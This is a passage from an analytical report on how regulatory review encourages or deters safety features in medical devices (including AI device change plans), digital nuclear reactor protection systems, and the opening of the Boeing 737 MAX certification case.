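This problem can arise with sterilisation, a safety mechanism. Many manufacturers sterilise devices with gamma rays from radioactive material. *Unintended consequences of the potential phase-out of gamma irradiation* (2018) explains that a company that switches to another method may need a new clearance or approval. If the method is novel, the FDA intends to inspect the factory before clearing the device, an inspection the company would avoid by keeping its old method. One sterilisation company said that clearance took nine months, although the process is supposed to take no more than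 90 days. The FDA's caution is reasonable, since a method that fails to sterilise an implant could infect patients.

### The first device of its kind

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which covers Class III devices, provides the best measurements of the burden of going first. An earlier, longer version appears in Stern (2014), *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*. Stern used the FDA's records of approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare how long the first device in each product code (the FDA's label for a narrow category of device) spent in review with how long later ones did. The sample included 847 approvals in 249 product codes, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

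The first device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the second, which implies about 28 months for a typical first device and 21 for a typical second. Drugs don't show the same delay for the first entrant. Earlier research that Stern cites found that the second drug in a market waited about a week longer than the first.

Stern estimated that a 7.2-month delay adds more than 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts this at $6.7 million on an average cost of $94 million. The estimate counts only what the invested money could have earned elsewhere. The delay also equals 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

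Companies describe longer waits than the FDA's records show. MedTech Europe's *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), the survey behind the cost figures above, reported an average of 54 months from a company's first contact with the FDA to approval of a high-risk device, compared with 11 months in Europe. The survey's figures probably differ from Stern's partly because the survey included time before the company applied.

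Stern then asked whether pioneers wait because reviewers struggle with new technology or because neither side knows what an application should contain. Implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, help separate these explanations. When the FDA reviewed the first one in the 1980s, its staff had to learn how the device interacted with the heart. In the late 1990s, manufacturers changed the design, for example by using two electrodes, and the FDA gave some of the new models their own product codes. Reviewers understood defibrillators by then, but the first models in the new codes were still delayed. More generally, once Stern accounted for whether a device was in a new code, whether its technology was new did not help explain how long review took.

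Approval times fell when the FDA explained what it wanted. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern looked at nine types of device with published FDA guidance and found that later applicants spent about 40% less time in review, a reduction of 6.1 months. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports reductions of 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents and 2.8 months for heart valves. Some of the improvement may have come from experience, since FDA staff had usually reviewed similar devices by the time they wrote the guidance. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can make review much faster for later applicants without accepting weaker evidence.

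Small companies were less likely to go first. Fierce Biotech reports that private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of devices that were the first of their kind. The delay may be the reason, because a small company has less money to cover its expenses while it waits. But a new kind of device may also need more research and larger trials, which would deter small companies even if review were quick.

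Stern did not study safety features separately. A device can be first in its code because it treats a disease in a new way, without any change in its safety. But the defibrillators suggest that review could discourage a safety mechanism if adding it changes the design enough for the FDA to assign a new code. The company may then face a pioneer's delay even though reviewers already understand the technology.

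### What happened when the FDA relaxed its review

Rogers studied the opposite situation, in which review suddenly became cheaper. The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class, and companies find it hard to predict which types it will move or when. Rogers collected the moves made from 1980 to 2015. The latest version of the study, from December 2025, covers 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers excluded moves from Class III that manufacturers had petitioned for, because companies may ask for lighter rules when they already have a product to sell.

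Rogers compared each device type with types that had similar records before the change, types that treated similar ailments, and types that the FDA moved only later. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused the later differences.

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%. Before the move, a typical device type had about eight patents and one submission a year. The number of companies making their first submission rose by 600%, but from a base of only one per decade for each type. Submissions increased by about 850% among companies with the least FDA experience and by about 50% among those with the most.

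The timing is good evidence that full approval had been holding back finished products. Submissions jumped immediately, too soon for new research to explain, while patents rose gradually, as they would if companies had started new research. Rogers suggests that some companies already had products that were too expensive to take through full approval. Others may have brought over devices they already sold in Europe, or found new uses for existing technology.

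There is less evidence that the products on the shelf included safety mechanisms. Patents that emphasised safety became more common on Rogers's main measure but not on alternative measures. Serious injuries and deaths did not change consistently, and Rogers's preferred comparison suggested that hospitalisations may have increased.

Safety did improve after device types moved from Class II to Class I and no longer needed clearance. Hospitalisations linked to these devices fell by 61% to 71% relative to what Rogers would have expected without the change, and the chance that a device type had at least one safety-related patent in a given year roughly doubled. On its face, this suggests that review had been keeping safety features out of devices.

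Rogers attributes the improvement to legal liability. In the 1990s, a company whose Class II device had injured someone could often defend itself in court by pointing to the device's FDA clearance. Once the device was moved to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. As this explanation predicts, safety improved most at large companies. A small company can go bankrupt and avoid paying damages in full, so the threat of a lawsuit has less effect on it.

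A later round of deregulation in 2015 helps separate the effects of liability from those of review, because the companies affected had already lost their legal protection and only the review requirement changed. If clearance had been keeping many useful safety features out of these devices, removing it should have made them safer, but Rogers found no detectable improvement. This is evidence against a large effect of avoidance on safety in simple, established devices. It doesn't rule out a small effect, because Rogers measured injuries and not the features themselves.

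Some of Rogers's estimates have changed as the data improved. A Cato Institute brief on the February 2023 version reported that moving devices from Class III to Class II had increased new entry tenfold and cut the price of related procedures by 40%. The later version shows a smaller increase in entry and no clear change in those prices. Both versions show the rise in patents and submissions.

These results are also a poor guide to novel mechanisms, because the FDA picks device types with relatively good safety records to reclassify. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II reduces the share of reported problems that are serious only once the type is about 30 years old. Engineers are still discovering how younger devices fail, and testing before sale teaches them more.

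### Radiation scanners after the 2009 overdoses

In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had changed the settings on a CT scanner, which combines many X-rays into a detailed image. Newspapers covered the case widely, patients sued the hospital and the manufacturer, and Congress held a hearing. An FDA investigation counted about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules but recommended improvements to their equipment and training.

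Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied how manufacturers responded. They identified eight patent categories for technologies that reduce radiation risk, such as shielding, dose control and fault detection, and compared them with other categories of radiation imaging. From 2010, each of the eight gained an average of 1.78 patents a year relative to the others, an increase of about 110%.

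Their data on FDA filings are more relevant to disclosure. CT scanners are Class II devices and need clearance. After the overdoses, filings for imaging devices that emit this kind of radiation rose by about 30% relative to other devices. Almost all of the increase came from filings whose public summaries contained the word "dose", often in phrases such as "dose reduction".

Companies did this while review was slowing. Galasso and Luo's *Online Appendices* (2020) show that the FDA began taking much longer to clear radiation devices in the last quarter of 2009. The number of companies active in each category still rose by about 26%. This is almost the opposite of the "don't tell" behavior that people described in drug manufacturing.

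Demand seems to be the main reason. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans for Medicare patients, but hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. This gave companies a market for safer scanners and a reason to mention dose control in their filings. Companies also had a good idea of what reviewers would want to see, because the industry's trade association published a standard for dose alerts in October 2010 and the FDA sent its recommendations to the association the next month.

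Before the scandal, manufacturers had mostly competed on image quality and speed. A different mathematical method for building the image could cut the radiation dose. Engineers had known about it for years, but companies had not used it because it was slower and, at first, made some aspects of the image worse. Galasso and Luo's account suggests that scanners lacked this method in 2008 because of what customers wanted, though an observer at the time might have blamed the FDA.

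Regulators, journalists and lawyers all began paying attention at about the same time, so the study cannot show how much the FDA's scrutiny contributed. Patents on risk-reducing technology dipped slightly in 2009 and 2010, a possible sign of deterrence. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies may have been waiting for the FDA to finish its investigation, but the dip was too small to distinguish from chance.

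### What buyers learn from testing

Review can also reward a company by giving buyers reliable evidence that its product works. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured the value of this evidence for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. From 2004 to 2013, the FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. The private bodies that certify devices in the EU checked only safety. As a result, European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

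American doctors knew more about the stents available to them than European doctors did. Researchers had published a trial for 85% of the stents that the FDA approved, compared with 20% of those sold only in the EU. To find out whether doctors valued this information, Grennan and Town compared European hospitals' use of stents that were in American trials with their use of stents that were not. As the trials proceeded, use of the tested stents became steadier and increased. Use of the other stents showed neither pattern, which suggests that doctors learned almost nothing about quality from ordinary experience.

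Grennan and Town then estimated the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers under different rules. They found that the EU could have increased this total by 5% to 8% by requiring more testing before sale, and that American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy. But their calculation treats the set of stents that companies had developed as fixed, so it leaves out the loss that concerns Stern and Rogers, which is devices that companies never developed because they expected the trials to cost too much.

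Testing a safety mechanism is therefore most valuable when buyers cannot judge the mechanism for themselves. A hospital can see that a stent is easy to insert, but it would need a trial to know whether a new coating prevents clots. In the decision rule, a trusted review increases V, the extra value of having a reviewer credit the mechanism. The maker of an effective coating might welcome a demanding review, provided it knew in advance what the trial had to show.

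### When scrutiny brings safety features in

Rogers's three kinds of deregulation and the CT scandal changed the cost of review and the reward for safety in different combinations.

| Episode | Cost of review | Reward for safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners after 2009 | Rose | Rose | More safety patents, and more filings that mentioned dose |
| Class II to Class I, 1990s | Fell | Rose, through liability | More safety patents and fewer serious injuries |
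| Class II to Class I, 2015 | Fell | Little change | No detectable change in injuries |
| Class III to Class II | Fell | Little change | Many more products, no clear change in safety |

Safety improved in the episodes where the reward for it increased, whether review became harder or easier. Where review became easier but the reward did not change, companies sometimes released many more products, but these were not clearly safer. Four episodes with different measures of safety cannot settle the question, but they suggest that for well-established devices, a company's benefit from a safety feature (B in the decision rule) usually matters more than the length of review.

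A dose alert on a CT scanner is a modest addition to a device with many predicates, so companies could claim it at limited cost. But a novel mechanism that raises new kinds of questions may require full approval, and a moderate increase in demand for safety may not cover the cost. Small companies with no published guidance to follow would find this hardest.

Scrutiny is therefore most likely to lead companies to add safety features when customers or courts punish harm and companies know how reviewers will judge those features. It is most likely to lead companies to leave out a safety feature when the feature would turn a familiar product into a new kind of product and would mainly benefit people who do not choose which product to buy.

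### AI devices and changes agreed in advance

Software that uses AI to read scans or estimate a patient's risk can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. Retraining the model can restore its accuracy, but the new version may need another review. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) reports that in the EU the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that stays fixed after release. This avoidance resembles Pfizer's decision to give up production sensors that needed regular adjustment.

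*AEGIS* reports that American manufacturers generally lock their models too, and counts more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026. It adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because companies do not have to report one. The regulator is therefore unlikely to notice if a company lets its model become less accurate.

Since December 2022, the FDA has had legal authority to approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. In its original filing, a company submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they create. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to a Class III device generally requires another submission, but that the company can skip it if the change follows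 the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung disease, have updated their product this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and show that it was no worse than the old version for particular patient groups.

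A plan covers only changes that the company can describe beforehand. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) notes that a plan does not let a device learn without supervision or serve a new purpose, or let the company swap in any model it likes. A plan would suit a company that expects to retrain a model every year on new scans, but it would help much less if engineers later invented a new kind of safeguard.

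Few companies have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Inexperience with the FDA does not seem to explain this, because the researchers concluded that companies with different levels of experience could generally get plans authorised. They attributed the low numbers to "unidentified barriers".

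Timing may be one such barrier. The FDA did not issue final guidance on plans for AI devices until December 2024, and companies would have designed many of the 794 devices before then. The FDA published guidance again in August 2025, with a flowchart and six detailed examples, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If unclear requirements were the main problem, the share of devices with plans should rise in the next few years.

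Other companies may be waiting for rivals to try the option first. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* predicted a wait-and-see approach because companies could not yet tell whether plans were saving time. A plan adds work to the first filing, when delay holds up the whole product, and can help only if the company later makes the planned changes. Some companies may not intend to update their software. The 5.4% figure doesn't show which of these explanations apply, because Dabek and colleagues counted plans that the FDA had authorised, not those that companies had considered and dropped.

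Regulators elsewhere are also adopting change plans. The proposed EU reform would allow them for medical devices, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators finalised its principles for them in 2026. Standards for devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

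## Nuclear reactors: digital safety controls and features left out of the safety case

A nuclear plant has two automatic emergency systems. The reactor protection system inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction if temperature, pressure or another reading passes a fixed limit. The second system starts emergency cooling. Both have several copies of the same equipment, called channels, so that one broken part cannot prevent a shutdown. At Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina, the reactor shuts down when any two of four channels detect a problem.

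American manufacturers originally built these systems with analogue electronics, which represent a reading as a continuously varying voltage or current. Digital systems convert readings into numbers and process them with software. They are more accurate, can check themselves for faults, and let operators retire equipment that is becoming obsolete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and major changes to them need its approval. When it approved a digital protection system for one plant in January, the NRC (2026) noted that much of the operating fleet still relied on analogue controls.

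Other countries adopted digital systems much earlier than the United States. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reported that Canada had introduced them 25 years earlier, and that Britain, France and Japan were building them into their newest plants. By 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International, all-digital protection systems were running in at least seven countries, and Oconee was about to become the first American plant to install one.

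### Which changes a plant can make by itself

A US plant's licence is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would handle a list of possible accidents. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out when an operator may change the plant without asking the NRC first. If a change fails the rule's tests, the operator must apply for a licence amendment.

The version of the rule that the National Research Council described in 1997 required a licence amendment if a change altered the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. It also required one if the change might make an accident or malfunction more likely or more serious, create a new type of accident or malfunction, or reduce a margin of safety. Since a revision took effect in 2001, an operator can accept a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction without an amendment,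 but must still apply for one if the change could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result.

An operator can probably replace the analogue controller on its main turbine with a digital one without prior NRC review. If the new controller fails, the turbine stops, and the safety analysis report already covers that event. In a digital protection system, every channel may run the same software, so one fault could disable them all, and the original analysis may not cover that failure. The operator also cannot easily show that the increase in risk is minimal, because engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail. For this reason, NRC staff wrote in 2002 that digital protection systems would probably need review before installation, and the NRC (2017) repeated the point in a draft notice.

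Some utilities told the National Research Council's committee that amendments were expensive, and that they set aside six months to a year for a digital review and half a million to several million dollars for a major change. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff disputed these figures and expected later reviews to be much shorter. The committee found that many utilities were reluctant to seek any change that needed prior approval.

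Operators installed digital equipment where they could avoid a license amendment. In the 1990s, Exelon began upgrading the non-safety-related systems that feed water to the steam supply at four plants. Duke replaced Oconee's main control system in 1998 and its turbine controls in 2004. By 2018, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, operators had largely finished converting equipment that was not safety-related but were only preparing to convert the rest.

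One would expect this pattern if review deterred operators, but they also had a commercial reason to start with turbines and feedwater. Power Magazine reports that Duke chose its projects according to their effect on plant operation. Before the 1998 upgrade, failures in the old control system commonly shut down an Oconee reactor twice a year, and each shutdown cost Duke electricity sales. Power Magazine found no such shutdowns after the upgrade. A protection system earns much less because it rarely has to act. The equipment that needed no review therefore also had the larger B in the decision rule used earlier.

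Under the rule, an operator that decided it needed no amendment still had to document why, and NRC inspectors could challenge the decision after the equipment was in place. The 2017 draft notice says inspectors had found weaknesses in some of these documents. Eric Benner, an NRC director, and Steven Arndt, a former NRC adviser, write in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (2021) that the NRC told the industry in 2013 that it had concerns about the guidance operators were using. Many companies then told the commission that they hesitated to pursue digital upgrades by either route until regulation became more predictable.

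### How long Oconee's review took

The Nuclear Energy Institute has said that the NRC took five years to review Oconee's digital protection system, according to Nuclear Energy Insider's *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*. The official dates show a more complicated history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2000 | NRC accepts the Teleperm XS digital platform, made by the company later called Areva, for use in US plants |
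| 14 February 2005 | Duke applies to install it at Oconee |
| 22 June 2006 | Duke withdraws the application |
| 31 January 2008 | Duke applies again |
| January 2010 | NRC approves the system |

The first application and its withdrawal appear in the NRC's *Duke Power Company LLC, Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2006). The second application is Baxter (2008), *License Amendment Request for Reactor Protective System/Engineered Safeguards Protective System Digital Upgrade*. The NRC (2010) announced its approval on 1 February.

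The approval came almost exactly five years after the first application, which is probably where the industry's figure comes from. But Duke had no application before the NRC for 19 of those months. The first application was pending for 16 months and the second, which succeeded, for 24, so the NRC had the project under review for about 40 months in all.

Duke withdrew the first application because Areva was still designing the software and hardware for Oconee and the NRC wanted to see the final documents. The second review was still large. Duke and its supplier sent the NRC 142 documents, and the NRC asked two rounds of questions and carried out four audits, two of them at Areva's test centre in Germany.

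In Nuclear Engineering International, H.M. Hashemian, who founded a company that develops reactor monitoring technology, blamed the delay mostly on Duke and Areva, which had departed from the NRC's guidance without giving it enough information to judge the alternatives. For example, Areva wanted to test the protection software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC would not let this replace the testing it normally required. It eventually accepted factory tests of the finished equipment, partly to avoid further delay.

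The NRC contributed to the delay too. It had never reviewed a complete digital protection system, and it issued new guidance while Duke was trying to meet the old guidance. Duke was unsure how much detail the NRC wanted. Areva had also changed its platform since the NRC accepted it in 2000, so Duke had to explain the changes. Duke was also revising the plant's approach to fire protection at the same time, and the American Nuclear Society reports that combining this with the digital project was harder than Duke had expected.

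The Oconee case therefore only partly supports the industry's complaint. Duke was at a disadvantage as the first applicant, partly because it was unclear what an application should contain, the same problem Stern found in medical devices. But Duke also applied with an unfinished design and an unreviewed test method, which would have caused delays even under clear rules.

### What operators said about the NRC

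In a survey by the trade publication Nuclear Energy Insider in about 2016, 39% of nuclear companies said a lack of US regulatory progress was their biggest challenge in adopting digital technology. The publication did not say how many companies answered, whether they were all operators, or what the other 61% named. The figure shows that the complaint was common, but it is weak evidence of how many upgrades companies gave up.

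John Connelly of Exelon, who led an industry task force on the subject, gave the same publication a more specific objection. The NRC would not approve a digital protection system until the equipment had passed its factory test. By then the operator had paid for the design and most of the hardware, and could lose that money if the NRC refused or demanded changes. Connelly said most operators could not tolerate that risk. In the decision rule, late approval makes R, the cost of a refusal, very large, so a company might decline to apply even if it thought refusal unlikely.

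Connelly also objected to the NRC's guidance on software faults. Under the guidance, the NRC assumed that a fault shared by all channels would occur unless the operator could show that the channels were different enough or simple enough to rule it out. Connelly argued that this contradicted operating experience and the industry's research.

### One fault in every channel

The NRC had a technical reason for its assumption. Redundancy protects against failures that happen independently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of four channels fails independently in one emergency out of 1,000. The system needs two working channels, so it fails only if at least three fail together, which happens in about four emergencies out of a billion. If all four channels run the same software, and a hidden error disables it in one emergency out of 100,000, the system fails about 2,500 times as often,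 even though the hardware is just as reliable.

A defect shared by redundant channels can make them all fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Analogue channels can also share a defect, but Benner and Arndt explain that software defects are harder to rule out by testing. An analogue circuit responds smoothly as its input changes, so engineers can test a sample of inputs and predict the rest with well-known physical models. In software, a minor error can cause unexpected behaviour at one particular combination of inputs, and no practical test covers every combination. The NRC therefore decided to examine how a company had developed its software as well as how the finished system performed, which required many more documents.

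The National Research Council's committee had criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for slow, customised reviews, but agreed that common-cause software failures were credible and that plants needed some diversity to guard against them. British and Finnish regulators shared this concern and required hardwired backups at Sizewell B and Olkiluoto 3 respectively. In late 2009, shortly before the NRC approved Oconee's digital system, regulators in Britain, France and Finland questioned whether Teleperm's subsystems were independent.

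A backup requirement is strict, but operators can plan for it. The committee found more disagreement about how operators should show they had enough diversity, and this was harder to plan for. The foreign cases suggest that caution about software did not by itself keep digital protection systems out of reactors, since regulators could require a backup and still allow the system.

### Cheap power and few new reactors

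Many of the early foreign digital systems were in new plants. The designers of a new reactor can choose digital controls from the start, while an operator replacing old controls must fit new cabinets and wiring into an existing plant during a refuelling shutdown. The United States built very few reactors between the 1990s and the 2020s. The NRC had accepted digital technology in principle for new designs by 1997, but utilities were not ordering new reactors.

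According to Benner and Arndt, manufacturers also had little reason to put their products through the long qualification process, because demand for digital equipment made specially for nuclear plants was low. An operator might therefore find few suitable products even if it was willing to face review.

But the shortage of new plants is not a full explanation. Sweden and Switzerland had digital protection systems by 2010, although neither had opened a reactor since the mid-1980s. Their operators had presumably replaced analogue equipment in existing plants.

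Low electricity prices gave operators a reason to modernise, but they also left less money for it and made long projects harder to justify. Nuclear Energy Insider reported that generating costs at US nuclear plants had risen by 28% in 12 years while cheap gas and renewable energy were holding down the price of power. Digital equipment could reduce costs, and Connelly claimed that converting analogue systems had cut losses from unplanned shutdowns by 95%. But a review of uncertain length is especially unwelcome to a company that needs its investment to pay off quickly and may close the plant if prices stay low.

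### The reforms of 2018 to 2023

In 2016, the NRC adopted a plan to make digital reviews more predictable. The main changes followed over several years:

- In May 2018, it clarified how operators could use 10 CFR 50.59 for less critical safety equipment, such as cooling for control rooms and support systems for emergency generators. An operator could rely on a reasoned assessment of the design, the quality of its development and its operating history.
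- In December 2018, it offered a new kind of review for major upgrades. The operator would submit one application in place of two, and the NRC would decide before the factory test, which addressed Connelly's main complaint.
- In 2020, it endorsed detailed industry guidance on applying 10 CFR 50.59 to digital changes.
- In May 2023, the commission allowed companies to use estimates of risk to justify how much protection they needed against common-cause failures.

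The 2018 clarification alone took three years and more than 50 public meetings. Operators then hosted 11 workshops, which NRC inspectors were to attend alongside the engineers whose work they would inspect. Including the inspectors was a sensible precaution, since drug companies had found that the FDA's front-line staff did not always follow its specialists' advice.

Digital upgrades seem to have become more common for the less critical equipment. Benner and Arndt reported widespread use of the 2018 clarification by 2021, and the NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory Infrastructure for Digital I&C* says the reforms led to more digital upgrades under 10 CFR 50.59. Both accounts come from people or offices that worked on the reforms, and neither gives the number of upgrades before and after.

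Several companies showed early interest in whole protection systems. Benner and Arndt listed applications that two companies were planning and said two others had announced similar intentions. In 2022, companies submitted two large applications, for Turkey Point in Florida and Limerick in Pennsylvania.

### Turkey Point and Limerick

Florida Power & Light applied on 30 July 2022 to replace Turkey Point's protection, emergency cooling and neutron-monitoring controls with digital ones. The NRC accepted the application for review that October. Florida Power & Light's *Request Temporary Suspension of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2023) asked the NRC to suspend work because unforeseen problems with the supply of materials had forced the company to reduce the project. The company expected to file a revised application in December 2023, but instead withdrew its application in June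 2024. Its *Withdrawal of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2024) says only that it had decided not to proceed "at this time".

The company never said that review caused it to abandon the Turkey Point project. Review may still have played some part, because the smaller project would have required the company to rewrite much of its application. The letters do not show whether having to do this affected the final decision.

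Constellation applied to upgrade Limerick on 26 September 2022. Its plan was more ambitious than Oconee's because it would combine three separate safety systems in a single digital one. The company put the cost at $167 million when it announced the approval (Constellation, 2026). The NRC first aimed to finish by March 2024, but it moved the date to October 2024 because Constellation was late in supplying information, according to its *Annual Update* on digital reforms (Dorman, 2023). The company had needed extra rounds of design work. It was still answering the NRC's questions about equipment testing in July 2025, and the NRC approved the upgrade in January 2026.

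The review therefore lasted 39 months, compared with 24 for Oconee's second application, even though the NRC had spent years streamlining the process. Limerick's novelty and Constellation's delays explain at least some of the difference. One of the reforms does seem to have worked as intended, by letting Constellation get a decision earlier in the project than Duke had. The NRC approved the system before Constellation had finished testing whether important components could withstand earthquakes, heat and electromagnetic interference, and made those tests a condition of restarting the reactor.

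Two applications, one of them withdrawn, are not enough to show that clearer review increased the use of digital protection systems. Even if more operators apply soon, the reforms may not be the cause. Most US plants now have licences to run for 60 years, and some operators want 80, so a new system has longer to pay for itself. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* reports that Limerick also had support from a Department of Energy programme. Limerick's approval may matter more than any guidance, because other operators can now see what a successful application looks like.

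The NRC has had trouble predicting demand for reviews of digital instrumentation and controls. In *Pre-Application Communication and Scheduling for Licensing Actions Related to Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2024), it asked operators to tell it voluntarily whether and when they planned to apply, so that enough specialists would be available. Industry wanted further changes. According to *Summary of February 19, 2025, Information Public Meeting* (González, 2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute complained that NRC regulations still tied operators to old technical standards and that the faster process did not cover related reviews, such as those of how staff would use the new control room.

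### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to license reactors faster. The next month, the agency shortened its standard schedules by about 47% on average, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. These schedules are targets rather than measured review times, and shortening them doesn't clarify what evidence an applicant needs. If the NRC can't resolve its doubts in time, it may refuse more applications, or applicants may have to do more work before they file.

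In July 2026, the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures, including two changes to 10 CFR 50.59. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, the first would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change increases risk no more than minimally. The second would let them change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking them. The first may do little for protection software unless engineers agree on how to estimate the software's failure rate, the difficulty that originally led the NRC to require review.

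Other reforms mainly concern new reactors. The first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the order lets applicants use test results from government demonstration projects (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). This could shift part of the first applicant's costs to the government. In November 2026, the agency also limited the work of its independent advisory committee to important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*). The committee's experts can do the most good on these issues, but if familiar designs skip a stage of review that novel ones must go through, a company has one more reason to choose a familiar design.

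### Installing a feature without taking credit for it

Nuclear companies can also limit review by installing a protective feature but leaving it out of the safety case, which is the argument that the plant is safe. A company that relies on a pump in its safety case is said to take credit for the pump, which must then usually meet strict standards for manufacture, testing and earthquake resistance. If the plant is safe enough without the pump, the company can install a cheaper one and take no credit for it.

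The main safety systems in Westinghouse's AP1000, a reactor design now operating at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are passive. In an accident, gravity and compressed gas move water into the reactor, and natural circulation carries heat away, so the plant can cool itself for 72 hours without an operator, a pump or a diesel generator. The AP1000 also has ordinary pumps that can cool the reactor, and diesel generators to power them. Westinghouse classed this equipment as not safety-related and generally did not count its help in the main accident analysis.

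The NRC had already decided how to treat this equipment. Its staff set out the approach in a 1994 policy paper on passive reactors, SECY-94-084. A company must calculate the plant's risk without the uncredited equipment, to see whether the passive systems alone keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. If they do not, the company must identify which other systems it needs to meet those goals, and the NRC gives those systems extra oversight. The company must also check whether the uncredited equipment could interfere with the passive systems.

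Leaving out the pumps is a sound, conservative choice when the safety case is meant to show that the plant meets a minimum standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passive cooling fails in one accident out of 10,000 and the pumps fail independently in one out of 100. The safety case uses the first figure, although both systems would fail together in only one accident out of a million. If the passive system actually fails ten times as often as the engineers estimated, the pumps still reduce the chance of losing all cooling to one in 100,000. The public gets extra protection, and the NRC does not have to settle every question about the pumps before licensing the plant.

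The same omission is misleading when someone uses the analysis to decide how to run the plant. In this example, an analysis without the pumps would show no harm in leaving them broken for a year, even though the risk of losing all cooling would be 100 times higher. The omission could also conceal a danger created by the extra equipment. If a tube breaks in a steam generator, for instance, a pump that keeps adding water may overfill the generator. A conservative analysis has to assume that equipment runs when running would make the accident worse.

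The AP1000's main protection system is digital. In case its software fails, Westinghouse added a separate actuation system, built with different technology, that can shut down the reactor and start some of the passive cooling. The main accident analysis does not rely on this backup, but the plant's risk assessment includes it. A company can therefore leave a feature out of the analysis that must meet the strictest standard and still tell the regulator what the feature does and how much it is likely to help.

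Disclosing a feature without relying on it separates the AP1000 from the drug companies accused of "don't tell". Disclosure gives the regulator a chance to ask questions. If a company leaves the feature out of its documents, nobody outside can check whether it interferes with other equipment or notice when it stops working. The regulator also learns nothing from the feature's record, so a company that later wants to take credit for a similar feature may have to start without any evidence the regulator has seen.

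## Aircraft: a flight-control function described so as to avoid review

A company can tell a regulator about a new feature but describe it as part of something the regulator already knows. Boeing did this with flight-control software on the 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months, killing 346 people. The Boeing case is better documented than any case of non-disclosure in drugs, medical devices or reactors.

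The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). The report's judgments about motive need some caution, but it quotes Boeing's internal records directly and includes Boeing's replies.

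### Why Boeing added the software

In 2011, Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new plane, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 NG. Because that plane sits low to the ground, engineers had to mount the new engines higher and further forward.

This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust when the nose was already high pushed it up further. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules call for a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

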